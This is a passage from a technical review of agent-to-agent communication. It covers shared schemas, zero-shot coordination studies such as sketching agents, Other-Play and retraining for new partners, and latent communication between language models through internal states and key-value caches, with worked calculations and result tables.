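one-way translators. With a shared vocabulary, each field needs one mapping into it and one out of it, which makes

$$2\times 10=20$$

mappings. For *n* fields the numbers are *n*(*n* − 1) and 2*n*. They are equal for three fields, at six each, so the shared vocabulary starts to save work with the fourth. An eleventh field would need 20 new translators but only two new mappings.

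The fields need all 90 translators only if each has to understand every other. If they only ever use eight of the 90, writing those eight is less work than writing 20 mappings. A hospital and a trading desk that communicate only with each other don't need a shared vocabulary just to reduce the number of translators.

Using a shared vocabulary also means translating each message twice. To match a direct translator that preserves the meaning of 95% of messages, each of the two mappings would have to preserve about 97.5%, if errors are independent. This may be achievable, since engineers can test each of 20 mappings more thoroughly than each of 90 direct translators.

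Agreeing on definitions is slow and can use up much of the time saved. Suppose each translator or mapping takes one person two weeks to build. The 90 translators then take 180 weeks of work and the 20 mappings take 40, a saving of 140 weeks before counting the time spent on agreement. If one specialist from each of the ten fields spends a day a week on definitions, together they will use up that saving in about 16 months. Definitions also change, so some of this work is ongoing.

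A shared vocabulary can lose detail as well. Suppose a hospital groups patients by age as 0–17, 18–64 and 65 or over, and an insurer uses 0–25, 26–64 and 65 or over. They share only the boundary at 65. If the shared vocabulary can contain only groups that both can calculate from their existing totals, it will have two groups, under 65 and 65 or over. The hospital then can't use it to report an outbreak among children.

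Making the shared vocabulary more detailed, for example by using each patient's exact age, would solve this, but both sides would have to go back to individual records, which takes more work and raises privacy concerns. An easier remedy is to let senders attach their own categories to the shared ones. Receivers that understand the extra detail can use it, and the others can ignore it.

### A rule for choosing

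The choice depends on how often agents exchange a fact, what a misreading costs and how many fields need the fact. Engineers can work through these questions for each fact on the requirement list:

1. If both sides already use the same standard term for it, keep that term.
2. If the exchange is rare and a misreading would be cheap, use free text and let the receiver ask questions.
3. If the exchange is frequent or a misreading would be expensive, put the fact in a fixed field with a written definition. The agents can negotiate a draft, as in Agora, but where mistakes are expensive a specialist from each side should approve the definitions.
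4. If four or more fields regularly exchange the fact with each other, define it in a shared vocabulary, and leave out terms that only one or two of them need.

Preventing misreadings can save much more money than reducing the cost of processing messages. Suppose a schema for monthly outbreak warnings costs $5,000 to write and check. If it lowers the share of misread warnings from 2% to 1%, and each misreading costs $200,000, it saves an average of $2,000 per warning and pays for itself by the third. If it saved only two cents per message in processing, recovering the $5,000 would take 250,000 messages, or more than 20,000 years.

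This suggests that messages between the hospital and the trading desk should have fixed fields for the disease, the count, the case definition, the period, the probability and whether the disease spreads before symptoms appear. They should also have room for free text, because no schema will cover everything about a new disease. If the hospital agent keeps using the free text for the same kind of fact, the engineers should add a field for it in the next version.

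## Train agents to be understood by strangers, or retrain them for a new partner

A schema covers only the facts its designers foresaw, and agents that learn their own code in training don't use one. Engineers can instead train these agents to be understood by strangers from the start, or retrain them when a new partner appears. The evidence for both methods comes almost entirely from small neural networks.

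### Sketches that strangers can read

The most encouraging result on prevention comes from *Drawing with Strangers*, a study by Jooyeon Kim in which agents draw instead of sending symbols. A drawing of a 7 can look like a 7 whoever draws it, while the symbol A doesn't look like an outbreak or anything else. One round goes like this:

1. The sender sees an image, such as a handwritten 7, and produces 20 strokes. Each stroke is a straight line with two end points, so the whole message consists of 80 numbers.
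2. A program turns the strokes into a picture of 64 by 64 pixels.
3. The receiver sees the drawing and ten images, one from each class, and picks the one that it thinks the drawing stands for. The right answer is a different 7 from the one the sender saw, so the agents have to communicate the class, not the exact image.
4. Training adjusts both networks. The method can calculate how moving each stroke slightly would have changed the receiver's answer, which tells the sender much more than a simple reward does.

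For each group size, Kim trained 16 groups that had no contact with each other. Within a group, every agent drew for every member and interpreted every member's drawings. Some groups worked with handwritten digits (the MNIST collection) and others with small photographs of animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10).

The study then paired senders from one group with receivers from another. Its score, zero-shot mutual intelligibility (ZMI), is the average success rate over all such pairs:

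$$\mathrm{ZMI}=\frac{1}{M(M-1)N^2}\sum_{g\neq g'}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{n'=1}^{N}P(\text{success}\mid n\text{ in }g\text{ sends},\;n'\text{ in }g'\text{ receives})$$

Here *M* is the number of groups and *N* the number of agents in each. This is the average of a cross-play matrix, excluding the home pairs. With 16 groups, there are 16 × 15 = 240 combinations of sending and receiving group. At 256 agents per group, each combination contains 65,536 pairs, so Kim estimated the scores from random samples.

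A fair comparison of group sizes depends on when training stops. If every agent gets the same amount of training, each pair in a large group has had little practice, and large groups may look bad only because they haven't finished learning. If every pair gets the same amount, an agent in a group of 256 trains 256 times as long as an agent on its own. Kim instead stopped training each group when its members reached a fixed success rate with each other, 95% for digits and 60% for photographs.

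| Images | Agents per group | Success within groups | Success between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 1 | 95% | 22.9% |
| Digits | 256 | 95% | 89.8% |
| Photographs | 1 | 60% | 15.7% |
| Photographs | 64 | 60% | 46.0% |

Guessing succeeds 10% of the time. A group of one is an agent that interprets its own drawings. For digits, the median success rate over the 240 combinations was 97.4%, while the average was 89.8%. Most groups therefore understood each other almost perfectly, but a minority of combinations did much worse, so someone connecting two particular groups would still have to test them.

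As the groups grew, drawings of each digit by members of the same group became less alike, and so did the receivers' judgements. Between groups, both became more alike. At the largest sizes, two agents' drawings were about equally similar whether the agents came from the same group or different ones.

The number of partners plausibly explains this. An agent with one partner can use any squiggle for a 7, but an agent with 255 partners that all draw a little differently has to recognise many versions of it and draw one that all the others will recognise. The safest features to rely on are those of the digit itself, which are the same for every group.

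To check this explanation, Kim produced reference sketches by optimising the strokes only for resemblance to the image, without a receiver. Larger groups produced drawings closer to these references. Agents whose drawings were further from the references did worse with strangers (correlations from −0.50 to −0.74). The drawings still looked highly abstract to people, so a supervisor may not be able to read a code that works between strangers.

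Making the networks four to five times larger without adding partners did not consistently help. Training one sender with many receivers, or one receiver with many senders, helped much less than letting every agent both send and receive. A hospital that trains 50 ward agents to report to one central agent is using the weaker arrangement, with many senders and one receiver.

Total training grew roughly in proportion to the number of agents, even though the number of pairs grows with the square of that number. Kim takes this as a sign that agents weren't learning a separate code for each partner. Training a group of 256 agents still takes far more computing power than training one.

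### Why larger groups did little for symbolic codes

Earlier studies found little benefit from larger groups. In *Emergent Communication at Scale*, Chaabouni, Strub and colleagues (2022) trained groups of 1, 10 or 50 sender-receiver pairs to communicate in messages of ten symbols from an alphabet of 20. The receiver had to find the right photograph among 1,024. On new photographs of faces, success was 89.0% with one pair, 91.1% with ten and 90.7% with 50. On more varied photographs, success fell slightly, from 96.1% with one pair to 95.8% with ten and 95.3% with 50.

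These figures don't contradict the sketching study, because Chaabouni and colleagues tested agents on new images, not with strangers from other groups. They found that a large group was more useful when less successful senders learned to imitate a more successful one, which raised success on faces with 50 pairs to 92.8%.

Michel, Rita and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Populations in Multi-Agent Communication*, explain why adding agents may change so little. A receiver that trains with many senders can learn each sender's code, as the fixed-role listeners of Toquebiau and colleagues did. Training then doesn't push the senders towards a shared code, however many there are.

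One remedy is to treat a sender and a receiver as one agent and train the receiver only on messages from its own sender. The sender still earns rewards when its neighbours' receivers understand it. Because those receivers no longer learn from its messages, the sender has to adapt to them.

Michel and colleagues tested this with 20 agents in a ring, each trained only with its two neighbours. They then paired agents that had never trained together. Each abstract object in the table is a list of four attributes with ten possible values each.

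| Objects | Partners | Ordinary training | Receiver trained only on its own sender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | Familiar | 97.1% | 99.8% |
| Photographs | New | 5.4% | 96.2% |
| Abstract objects | Familiar | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| Abstract objects | New | 7.8% | 40.4% |

The change added only about 5% to the training time. A related remedy, from *On the role of population heterogeneity in emergent communication*, is to give agents different learning speeds. According to the review *Learning and communication pressures in neural networks* (2024), it was important for senders to learn much faster than receivers. That fits the explanation above, since a slow receiver can't keep up with every sender's private code.

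When Toquebiau and colleagues made agents play 10, 100 or 500 rounds in a row with the same partner before changing partners, success fell as the runs got longer.

However, these "new partners" all belonged to the same population, so a chain of contacts connected them. Two separate rings would have settled on different symbols, because nothing in the game favours one symbol over another. On average, agents from one ring would have understood agents from the other no better than by guessing, however many members the rings had.

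Sketches avoid this problem because they aren't interchangeable. Kim's agents used separate networks for drawing and interpreting, and every receiver trained on every sender's drawings. They could therefore have learned each other's private styles, as in ordinary training, yet strangers still understood them. This suggests that resemblance is essential for strangers to understand each other, and that larger groups push agents to use it. But Kim didn't repeat the experiment with arbitrary symbols, and the studies differ in many other ways, so the comparison is indirect.

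### Other-Play and the problem of free symbols

If arbitrary labels cause the trouble, engineers can make them useless during training. Hu and colleagues did this in 2020 with a method called Other-Play, in which each agent trains with a partner that sees a randomly relabelled version of the same game. The agents look for the pair of strategies that does best on average over the relabellings:

$$\pi^*=\arg\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{\phi\sim\Phi}\;J\big(\pi^1,\phi(\pi^2)\big)$$

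*J* is the expected score, π<sup>1</sup> and π<sup>2</sup> are the two players' strategies, and Φ is the set of relabellings that leave the game unchanged. In the lever game, these relabellings can swap the nine levers worth 1 point with one another but never move the lever worth 0.9, so both agents learn to choose it.

In Hanabi, the five card colours are interchangeable, so they can be relabelled in 120 ways. If two players use different labels, one player's red may be the other's blue. A secret rule such as "a red hint means discard your first card" then fails, but players can still point out which cards share a colour.

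| Training method | Score with training partner | Score with agents from other runs |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Standard with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Standard, also predicting which cards are playable | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| The same with Other-Play | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Agents trained with Other-Play performed almost as well with their own partners as agents trained without it. But somebody has to supply the list of relabellings, and the method doesn't remove every secret rule. One agent used a hint of *any* colour to mean "play your fifth card", which works however you relabel the colours. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021) showed in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* that when several best strategies are incompatible with each other, Other-Play doesn't choose between them consistently. Their improved version breaks such ties, but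 they point out that zero-shot coordination was meant to avoid arbitrary tie-breaking.

Hu and colleagues also trained two separate populations of four Hanabi agents each. Pairs from different populations scored about 20, compared with 23.5 for pairs from the same population. The mixed pairs did fairly well because they rarely gave colour hints, which the two populations used in very different ways. A high score between strangers can therefore mean that they avoid the messages they would misunderstand.

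Other-Play can't produce a shared code when the symbols are completely interchangeable, because no code can succeed if A, B and C change places at random in every round. Bullard, Kiela and colleagues (2021) show in *Quasi-Equivalence Discovery for Zero-Shot Emergent Communication* that strangers can still agree on a code if some messages take more effort to send than others and some situations are more common than others. The message that takes the least effort then stands for the most common situation, just as Morse code uses a single dot for E, the most common letter in English.

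Suppose that 70% of reports say "no outbreak", 25% "contained" and 5% "spreading", and that messages can be one, two or three characters long. If the commonest report gets the shortest message, the average length is

$$0.70\times 1+0.25\times 2+0.05\times 3=1.35$$

characters, and every other assignment is longer. Two groups that both minimise length will therefore reach the same code without ever meeting. But they must agree on the frequencies. An infectious-disease ward might report "contained" most often, in which case its one-character message would be the traders' two-character message.

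Bullard and colleagues also automated the search for relabellings. Their program trains several pairs separately, looks for relabellings that turn one pair's strategy into another's, adds these to the list for Other-Play and repeats. In their small games, this did as well as Other-Play given the correct list from the start.

### Choosing which partners to train with

An agent learns little about strangers from training with a hundred nearly identical partners. *PopGen* (2026) notes that how well training with a population works depends on how differently its members behave, so it generates partners from written descriptions. Gupta, Lanctot and Lazaridou (2021), in *Dynamic population-based meta-learning for multi-agent communication with natural language*, had already used populations to train agents that communicate in natural language. They wanted the agents to cope with familiar partners,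 unfamiliar ones and people.

Training with varied partners can still leave agents unprepared for strangers if the partners vary in the wrong way. In *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026), agents trained by two established population methods did worse when their new partners were generated by a different procedure, while agents trained with partners based on the limits of human perception and movement showed no drop in performance. The agents in this study shared control of a task rather than exchanging messages, but a similar weakness seems likely in communication.

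Training with a hundred clinical partners might stop a hospital agent from using private codes, but it would give the agent no reason to mention disrupted supplies. A few simulated purchasing and trading agents would provide that reason, and they could be quite crude as long as they need the same facts as real outsiders to act correctly.

### Retraining for a new partner

Prevention may come too late for agents already in use. Pitzer and Mihai (2026), in *Learning to Communicate Across Modalities*, tested how quickly an agent can adapt to a partner that perceives the world differently. A sender heard a sound, such as a dog barking, and a receiver had to pick the matching object from several candidates. The two could exchange up to ten messages, each a string of ones and zeros, before the receiver decided.

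They trained a sender with a receiver that saw images, and separately trained another receiver on sounds. Then they connected that sender to the sound receiver and continued training. The original training had lasted 200 epochs, or passes through the training examples.

| Epochs of retraining | Accuracy with original partner (images) | Accuracy with new partner (sounds) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.5% | 9.2% |
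| 2 | 82.0% | 53.3% |
| 15 | 77.7% | 75.4% |
| 20 | 76.3% | 79.6% |
| 100 | 71.2% | 84.2% |

At first the new pair did no better than guessing, even though both agents now worked with sounds, so a shared sense was not enough to give them a shared code. Two epochs of training fixed much of the problem and barely affected performance with the original partner. Further training helped the new pair less and hurt the original pair more, because the sender was changing a code that the original receiver still relied on.

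The best stopping point depends on how much of the sender's work is for each partner. If *w* is the share of messages that go to the new partner, overall accuracy is

$$A=w\,A_{\text{new}}+(1-w)\,A_{\text{original}}$$

Going from 2 epochs to 15 adds 22.1 points with the new partner and costs 4.3 with the original one. That is worthwhile if 22.1*w* is greater than 4.3(1 − *w*), which means that *w* must exceed about 16%. The same calculation for the other steps gives this rule:

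| Share of messages to the new partner | Best of the five stopping points |
|---|---|
| Below 1% | No retraining |
| 1–16% | 2 epochs |
| 16–25% | 15 epochs |
| 25–53% | 20 epochs |
| Above 53% | 100 epochs |

*w* should also reflect how much harm an error does with each partner. If the new partner receives 20% of the messages but an error there does four times as much harm, the two partners count equally (0.2 × 4 = 0.8 × 1), and the best choice moves from 15 epochs to 20. If accuracy with the original partner must stay above 80%, the 2-epoch version is the only retrained one that qualifies, and accuracy with the new partner is then 53.3%.

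The exact boundaries are uncertain because they come from one small experiment, and differences of a point or two between neighbouring rows may be chance. Engineers would have to measure the two curves for their own agents, on examples neither agent had trained on, and save a copy of the sender at each step so they can restore an earlier version.

The sender may also learn to treat its partners differently. After 15 epochs, its accuracy with the new receiver rose sharply once the two had exchanged their first messages. Pitzer and Mihai suggest that the first reply helps the sender recognise which partner it has. A sender that only broadcasts warnings receives no reply, so it can't identify its partner this way.

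Another option is to keep two copies of the sender, one for each partner. That protects the original partner completely, but someone has to maintain both copies and make sure each message comes from the right one. Retraining only the new receiver would also leave the sender's code unchanged, but the receiver might then understand its former sender less well. Pitzer and Mihai did not compare these options.

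Retraining won't remove every difficulty between agents that observe different things. With five-bit messages, a sender and receiver that had trained together, one using sounds and the other images, reached 70% accuracy, compared with 87% for a pair that both used sounds. With ten-bit messages, the figures were 81% and 82%. Hospital and trading agents may likewise need longer messages than two hospital agents.

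### What carries over to language-model agents

Language models have an advantage over these networks because they already share a vocabulary. In *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026), Hanabi teams that mixed Grok 3 Mini and o4-mini scored between all-Grok and all-o4-mini teams, whereas older Hanabi agents did much worse with strangers than with their own partners. The authors call their evidence preliminary, but it suggests that two language models are unlikely to need 15 epochs of retraining before they can exchange a simple hint.

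Engineers often can't retrain a commercial model, but they can change its instructions. The evidence on how much this helps is mixed. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, found that leading models struggled to coordinate with independently developed partners even in very simple games. The models had a limited grasp of the coordination problem, reasoned poorly about what their partners believed, and made poor use of the meanings of words, which could have helped them choose the same option. Hayler and colleagues propose "coordination-friendly definitions" as a remedy.

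*Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (2026) reports much better results. Coding agents, which are language models that write and run programs, were given the goal of playing well with unseen partners. They achieved the best results so far between separately developed players in two cooperative games, Overcooked V2 and Yokai, although they could practise only with copies of their own strategy. They may have done so much better because they could test and revise a strategy before meeting a partner. If so, a hospital agent told to write for strangers may also need to test its messages. It could draft a warning, give it to a copy of the model that lacks the agent's memory, and revise whatever the copy misreads.

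Memory could replace some retraining. A hospital agent can keep one set of notes on writing to the trading desk and another on writing to the wards. Adding to the first set leaves the second unchanged, so adapting to a new partner should harm communication with old ones much less than retraining would, as long as the agent knows whom it is addressing.

Agents can also update their model of a partner during a task. *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (2026) describes an agent that does this and changes its plans accordingly. It predicted its partner's actions about as accurately as a competing agent did, but it acted on its predictions more consistently and duplicated less of its partner's work. Its scores still varied a great deal from partner to partner.

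Rotating agents between teams is the counterpart to training them with many partners. A newcomer doesn't know a team's shorthand, so the others have to explain it or stop using it. But if agents rotate only within the hospital, the shorthand may spread until the whole hospital uses it. The rotation should therefore include some agents from outside, or copies with no memory of earlier conversations.

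Agents can also apply a rough version of the idea behind the sketches by sending the evidence along with the label. An outsider can't interpret "alert level orange" but is much less likely to misread "14 cases, 9 with a positive laboratory test". Engineers could imitate Other-Play by shuffling the names of alert levels between practice conversations, so that agents can't learn to rely on a particular name such as "orange".

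None of these studies tested rotation, shuffled labels or separate notes on messages between language-model agents from different fields. Rotation would be fairly simple to test. Engineers could run ten hospital teams with fixed members and ten whose members change daily, all on the same model and tasks. After two weeks, they would give each team's warnings to the same trading agent and compare how often it acts correctly on warnings from fixed and rotating teams. The rotating teams should exchange members only within small, separate clusters of teams, because if all ten exchanged members, they would develop one shared vocabulary and count as a single observation.

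## Connect models that exchange internal states instead of text

Schemas, glossaries and retraining all change the messages that agents write, but some developers would rather do without written messages. In latent communication, one model passes its internal states, the numbers it computes while processing text, directly to another. Each model learns its own way of representing information as numbers, so incompatible representations are an obstacle from the first message, whereas two models that write English can at least exchange messages, even if they misread some.

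### The case against text, and a reply

Communicating in text takes computation because the sender has to generate a message one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the receiver then has to process all of it again. Text also loses information. One token can convey at most about 15 to 17 bits, according to *Beyond Tokens*, a survey of latent communication (Liu, 2026). The model's internal state behind that token consists of thousands of numbers, which can also represent the alternatives the model considered and how likely each one was.

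*Why do AI agents communicate in human language?* argues that many different internal states can produce the same sentence, so the receiver can't work out which one the sender was in. The resulting error grows as agents pass messages on, and the paper concludes that better prompts or more memory can't remove it.

But the receiver rarely needs the sender's whole state. If a hospital model rates an outbreak as probably contained but gives a 45% chance that it is spreading, it can write "45%", which is the number the trading agent's decision depends on. Agents can also ask questions or go back to the original message, which keeps errors from growing. The paper itself acknowledges that ordinary language has irreplaceable advantages for debugging and human oversight.

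### Identical models, variants and different families

Two copies of the same model represent everything in the same way, so either can continue from an internal state the other computed, as long as the state enters at the right layer.

Variants of a model, such as different sizes or copies with extra training, are harder to connect. *Think Before You Speak* (2026) notes that Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B, models from Alibaba with about 8 and 4 billion parameters, both have 36 layers and store their intermediate results in the same shape, so engineers can insert one model's results directly into the other. However, Liu warns that extra training can change what these results mean without changing their shape. If a hospital and a fund each specialised a copy of the same model, one copy could accept the other's intermediate results but might misread them.

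Models from different families can differ in their number of layers, how many numbers they use to represent each token, and how they divide text into tokens. Connecting them normally requires an adapter that converts one model's states into a form the other can use, as in stitching.

### Final-layer states and the key-value cache

One option is to feed the sender's final-layer states, one list of numbers per token, to the receiver in place of words. The states must be converted even when the two models are identical, because the input layer normally takes word embeddings, the numbers that represent words in the vocabulary. *StateBridge* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that final-layer states in Qwen3-4B are about 140 times as large as its word embeddings.

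The other main option is to send the key-value cache. As a model generates text, it draws on earlier tokens. For each of these tokens, every layer has stored keys, which determine when the token is relevant, and values, which hold the information it contributes. A model that receives the cache can draw on text it has not processed itself.

Caches are large. In Qwen3-4B, each of the 36 layers stores eight keys and eight values per token, and each of these consists of 128 numbers. That makes

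$$36\times(8+8)\times128=73{,}728$$

numbers per token, or about 147 kilobytes at two bytes each. The cache for a 184-token question takes up 27 megabytes.

### Orthogonal alignment

The simplest way to convert states is to rotate them. Suppose two models have processed the same inputs and use equally many numbers for each. Let *X* be a table of the sender's states, with one row per input, and *Y* the same for the receiver. Orthogonal alignment finds the matrix *W* that brings *XW* closest to *Y*:

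$$\min_{W}\;\lVert XW-Y\rVert_F^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad W^{\top}W=I$$

The condition limits *W* to rotations and reflections, which preserve all distances and angles between inputs. Expanding the square gives

$$\lVert XW-Y\rVert_F^2=\lVert X\rVert_F^2+\lVert Y\rVert_F^2-2\,\mathrm{tr}(W^{\top}X^{\top}Y)$$

Only the last term depends on *W*, so the best *W* makes that trace (the sum of the matrix's diagonal entries) as large as possible. A singular value decomposition splits *X*<sup>⊤</sup>*Y* into a rotation, a stretch and another rotation, *U*Σ*V*<sup>⊤</sup>. The solution keeps the two rotations and drops the stretch:

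$$W=UV^{\top}$$

In this invented example, the hospital model's first number represents how severe an outbreak is, and its second represents whether the disease spreads before symptoms appear. One trading model represents both, and another represents only severity.

| Outbreak | Hospital model | Full trading model | Coarse trading model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe, spreads before symptoms | (2, 1) | (−1, 2) | (0, 2) |
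| Severe, spreads only afterwards | (2, −1) | (1, 2) | (0, 2) |
| Mild, spreads before symptoms | (−2, 1) | (−1, −2) | (0, −2) |
| Mild, spreads only afterwards | (−2, −1) | (1, −2) | (0, −2) |

For the full trading model, the calculation gives

$$X^{\top}Y=\begin{pmatrix}0&16\\-4&0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}16&0\\0&4\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\-1&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad W=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\-1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

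This *W* is a quarter turn. It maps (2, 1) to (−1, 2), and it maps all four outbreaks exactly to their positions in the full trading model.

For the coarse model, the −4 in *X*<sup>⊤</sup>*Y* becomes 0, because nothing in that model varies with early spread. The quarter turn is still among the best rotations, but it now leaves every outbreak one unit from its target. The rotated states still contain the distinction, but in a direction the coarse model has never used, so the distinction may well have no effect on that model.

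Without the restriction to rotations, a matrix can map both (2, 1) and (2, −1) to (0, 2). The alignment error is then zero, but only because the matrix erases the difference between the two vectors. A small alignment error therefore doesn't guarantee that the message is preserved.

### StateBridge

Peng and colleagues use orthogonal alignment to send final-layer states between agents without training anything:

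1. The sender generates its message, and the system keeps the final-layer states of the last 64 tokens.
2. It pairs each state with the word embedding of the token the sender chose, then centres both sets and rescales them so that no direction dominates.
3. It calculates the rotation, applies it to the states, and gives them the spread of the word embeddings.
4. It shrinks each state to the size of a typical word embedding and moves it 30% of the way towards the nearest word.
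5. The receiver gets the 64 results in front of its own prompt.

They tested this on teams of four agents (a planner, a critic, a refiner and a judge) that answered questions in mathematics, programming, science and medicine. The table gives average scores over five benchmarks for Qwen3-4B and OLMo3-7B, and over eight for the other models. LatentMAS is an earlier method that sends the key-value cache.

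| Model | One agent | Text | LatentMAS | StateBridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 71.6 | 78.9 | 80.0 | 82.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.6 | 70.2 | 71.8 | 74.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 76.9 | 78.1 | 76.4 | 81.0 |
| OLMo3-7B | 71.8 | 73.9 | 55.1 | 76.7 |

StateBridge scored 2.8 to 4.1 points higher on average than exchanging text. Replacing the rotation with an ordinary regression, which can distort distances, lowered Qwen3-4B's average from 82.4 to 74.9. In a later comparison, *J-Comm* (2026) reported that StateBridge outperformed three rival methods on graduate-level science questions but trailed J-Comm's own method in mathematics.

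All four agents in a team ran on the same model. The results cover two model families but not transfer between them, which Peng and colleagues leave to future work.

It is also unclear how much the states add to the text. When there are fewer points than dimensions, the rescaling in step 2 makes all the points nearly equidistant. A message's 64 states and its 64 word embeddings then form almost the same shape, so the rotation can align them, and step 3 returns something close to the original word embeddings. Fitting one rotation to many messages would avoid this. Sending the last 64 tokens as plain text would be a useful check, but the paper's baselines don't include it.

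Peng and colleagues give an example in which the critic restated the planner's diagnosis from the states alone and used "koilonychia", a medical term for misshapen nails that wasn't in the last 16 tokens. But the critic's prompt also contained the exam question, so it could have inferred the term from the question.

### Dense cache alignment

In *See What I See, Know What I Think*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) connect different models through the key-value cache. They first had Qwen3-4B send caches to a copy of itself and erased parts of them. When the receiver was also given the question, it solved 88.3% of school maths problems with only 10 of the cache's 288 parts, and 91.7% with all of them. Without the question, its accuracy stayed low even with 150 parts. A receiver that depends on the sender for its facts, as a trading agent would, therefore needs nearly the whole cache.

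The adapter pairs layers at similar relative depths and converts each part of the cache with its own small network. In the first phase of training, both models process the same text, and the adapter learns to turn the sender's cache into the one the receiver computed for itself. In the second phase, it learns to produce caches that let the receiver answer questions correctly, with the question hidden from the receiver half the time.

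The first phase trains the adapter to match the receiver's own cache. If a specialised receiver, such as a trading model, doesn't represent early spread, the adapter learns to remove that distinction, like the regression that fits the coarse model perfectly. The second phase could restore the distinction only if the training answers depended on it and the receiver could learn it from the cache.

The table shows two links to Qwen3-4B, one from Qwen3-8B and one from Mistral-7B, which belongs to a different family. In each link, both models received the question. Chen and colleagues fitted the adapter on training questions from the first three subjects.

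| Test | Qwen3-4B alone | Qwen3-8B, text | Qwen3-8B, cache | Mistral, text | Mistral, cache |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths (GSM8K) | 82.4% | 89.4% | 91.8% | 72.3% | 90.4% |
| Competition maths (MATH-500) | 44.2% | 63.2% | 83.4% | 46.2% | 79.6% |
| School science (ARC-Challenge) | 89.2% | 91.0% | 93.0% | 78.3% | 91.3% |
| General knowledge (MMLU-Redux) | 65.0% | 79.4% | 77.9% | 66.0% | 74.5% |
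| Medical exams (MedQA) | 47.7% | 66.5% | 66.3% | 54.2% | 62.0% |
| Science facts (OpenBookQA) | 88.0% | 87.0% | 89.6% | 75.2% | 83.8% |
| Computation (trillion operations) | 9.2 | 33.9 | 8.0 | 15.2 | 7.6 |

Across six pairings of Qwen3 models, sending caches worked better than sending text on all three subjects used in training, and took an estimated 23% to 38% as much computation. Text did better on general knowledge in all six pairings and on medical exams in five.

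Some of the gain probably came from training the adapter rather than from the sender. Qwen3-8B scored 49.2% on competition maths by itself, so neither model alone came close to the 83.4% they reached together. With Qwen3-4B as the receiver, replacing the 8-billion-parameter sender with a 14-billion-parameter one barely changed the general knowledge score (77.9% and 77.7%).

Chen and colleagues also hid the question from the receiver. The receiver then scored 93.6% on school science with the cache from Qwen3-8B, compared with 23.7% with text, about the same as guessing. This shows that caches can carry real content, but the comparison understates what text can do. With Mistral as the sender, the receiver scored 75.4% with text on the same test, so text can convey what the receiver needs if the sender writes it down.

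When Mistral was the sender and the question was hidden from the receiver, sending text worked better than sending the cache on all three subjects the adapter hadn't been trained on, including medical exams (51.8% against 41.0%). This test is the closest to communication between a hospital and a trading desk, because the models come from different families, the receiver lacks the facts, and the subject is new to the adapter.

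### Whether the receiver uses the message

Shuffling the messages, as in a cross-play test, can separate the effect of a message from that of the adapter's training. *Draft-KV* (Wu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) tried this on Cache-to-Cache, an earlier adapter method, and on LatentMAS. On school science, Cache-to-Cache raised a small Qwen3 model's score from 39.1% to 54.5%, but the score was still 54.1% with messages about the wrong questions. In the five cases examined, the correct message added at most 0.6 points over a wrong one.

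Wu and colleagues suspected that the senders were passing on too little of their own work. In Cache-to-Cache, the adapter gets the cache the sender computed while reading the question. In Wu and colleagues' method, the sender first drafts an answer, and the adapter gets the states it computed while writing. A Qwen2.5 model with half a billion parameters scored 37.5% on general knowledge by itself, 78.0% with the correct message from Qwen3-8B and 36.4% with a wrong one. It scored 72.1% when it received the same draft as text. The method also worked with Llama-3.2-3B, a Meta model, as the sender, though its lead over text was smaller (64.7% against 63.0%).

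The two models also answered questions for which each held half the evidence. On one set, the small model got 32.3% right alone, 34.6% with text from Qwen3-8B and 42.5% with the states. But a message about the wrong question lowered its score to 15.1%, and a person couldn't tell from the numbers in it that the message was wrong.

*Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (Zhang and Emu, 2026) adds another control, in which the receiver generates its own message using the same amount of computation. In one test of LatentMAS, the receiver scored 5.2 points higher with the sender's message about the correct problem than with one about a different problem, but no higher than with its own message, so the content helped but didn't have to come from a second agent.

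### How architecture limits transfer

In *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, Cárdenas Piepereit (2026) tested whether one model's state can steer a model from another family. A small trained network converted the sender's states for use by the receiver. The first test compared the converted state for a question with the receiver's own states for 20 questions, to see whether the closest was the one for the same question. It was in 45–50% of cases for three pairs drawn from Qwen2, Microsoft's Phi-3 and Mistral, compared with 5% expected from guessing. For FLAN-T5, a Google model that reads text in both directions, the rate was exactly 5%.

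The second test put the converted state into the receiver while it was generating text, then checked whether the output was closest to the right question. This worked in 7 of 30 trials from Qwen2 to Phi-3, compared with none when the state came from a wrong question. It never worked for the two pairs with Mistral as the receiver, although their states had matched just as well in the first test. Even the successful outputs were only loosely related to the question. After receiving the state for a question about how many wheels a bicycle has, the model wrote about how many legs animals have.

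These failures show that matching states are weak evidence that the receiver will act on a message. But the experiment ran only thirty trials and inserted a single state at one layer, so it doesn't show that some architectures can never be connected. Chen and colleagues converted whole caches and got useful messages out of Mistral, though they used it only as the sender.

### A test with specialised models

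None of these experiments connects models specialised in different fields. Several, including tests of *HyLaT* (2026), a method that mixes text and internal states, give medical questions to general models. The closest approach is to give general models different facts, as Wu and colleagues did. *Dual-Cache Latent Space Communication between Heterogeneous Language Models* (2026) likewise connects models that hold complementary evidence, and notes that earlier cache methods assumed overlapping content.

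A direct test could work like this:

1. Train one copy of an open model on clinical text and another on market text, then repeat the experiment with models from different families.
2. Give the clinical model facts about outbreaks and the trading model facts about airlines, so that the right order depends on both. Include pairs of outbreaks that differ only in whether the disease spreads before symptoms appear.
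3. Fit the adapter on some diseases and test it on others.
4. Compare five conditions: no message, a text warning containing every fact the trader needs, the correct states, states from another outbreak, and states that the trading model generates for itself.
5. Run the same comparison between two clinical models, with one of them placing the orders.

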